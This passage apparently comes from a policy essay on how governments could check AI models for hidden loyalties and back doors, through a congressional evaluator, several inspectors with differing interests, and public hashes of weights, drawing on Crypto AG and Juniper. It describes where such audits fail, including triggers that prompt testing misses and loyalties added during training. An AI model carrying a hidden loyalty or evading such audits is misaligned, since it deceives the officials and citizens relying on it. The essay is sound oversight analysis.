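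Neither government could easily settle the question for the other. If China demanded NVIDIA's designs, CNITSEC might do the inspection, and NVIDIA would have to worry about how the MSS would use any flaw CNITSEC found. If the US government vouched for the chips, Chinese buyers would have good reason to doubt it, given the Crypto AG case. Attestation wouldn't resolve the dispute either, since a chip's signed statement depends on keys that its maker controls.

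### An evaluator that answers to Congress

FAI proposes that Congress create an evaluator outside the president's control. It could be a new body or part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. Dillingham and colleagues also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use. It would report to Congress and publish its results where possible.

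Such an evaluator would have one technical advantage. Lamerton and Roger's audits worked better when the auditor knew whom the model might be serving, and anyone checking for loyalty to the executive can start with the president and a few senior officials. But those are the names an evaluator controlled by the White House would be most likely to omit.

However, FAI goes too far in suggesting that regular audits would let a company truthfully tell officials that nobody could insert a back door without detection. Even with the right name, most of Lamerton and Roger's questions failed to reveal the loyalty. A company could honestly say that there was a serious risk of getting caught, which might be enough to deter a cautious official.

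Congress has its own conflicts of interest, since the president's party may control it and its leaders might like a model that favours them. Forethought adds that legislatures often lack the access and technical capacity to oversee how governments use AI. Developers often can't provide this oversight either, because government contracts forbid them to keep any data about how agencies use their models. Forethought therefore recommends that agencies keep comprehensive logs as federal records. Without logs, a congressional evaluator could examine the model but wouldn't know what instructions an agency had given it.

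FAI wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models now, since congressional staff mostly use the same products as the public. This testing costs little and requires no new law. But it would not cover versions made for the government, such as Claude Gov, and researchers who can only send prompts would miss most back-door triggers.

### Several inspectors and public hashes

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders. Inspection can be shared in the same way. If three inspectors work independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of finding a particular back door, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But if they all use the same scanner, they will probably miss the same back doors.

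The inspectors also need different interests, because adding more of them doesn't help if they all benefit from keeping quiet. From 1976 the intelligence agencies of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France cooperated in an alliance called Maximator. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*, they exchanged the algorithms used in Crypto AG's weakened devices so that they could break other countries' diplomatic messages. All five benefited from keeping the weaknesses secret, and the report gives no sign that any of them warned the customers.

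A better group for a US government model might include a congressional evaluator, a technical team chosen by the opposition party, and an auditor from an allied country that plans to buy the same model. Each would have a reason to publish something that another might want to hide. Having more inspectors means more people could misuse what they read, so inspectors should not receive copies of the weights.

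Rival states are unlikely to let each other inspect their closed models, but each can already inspect the other's open ones. CrowdStrike has tested DeepSeek, for example, and Chinese researchers can examine American open models in the same way. These inspectors have an obvious bias, but their opponents can run the same tests on the same model files.

That requires everyone to have the same file, which public hashes can help confirm. Developers could publish the hash of every version they deliver. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording hashes of a model's weights to guard against someone swapping in a poisoned copy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

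A public list might have made Crypto AG's two product lines harder to hide, because customers could have seen that the Swiss government was getting a different product. The company could still have invented an innocent reason for the difference. AI developers often have legitimate reasons to offer different versions, such as special training for classified work, so inspectors need to examine each version separately.

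Hashes would not have helped Juniper's customers, because the company's official releases contained the intruder's change. Hashes also can't reveal a loyalty that a developer added under pressure during training.
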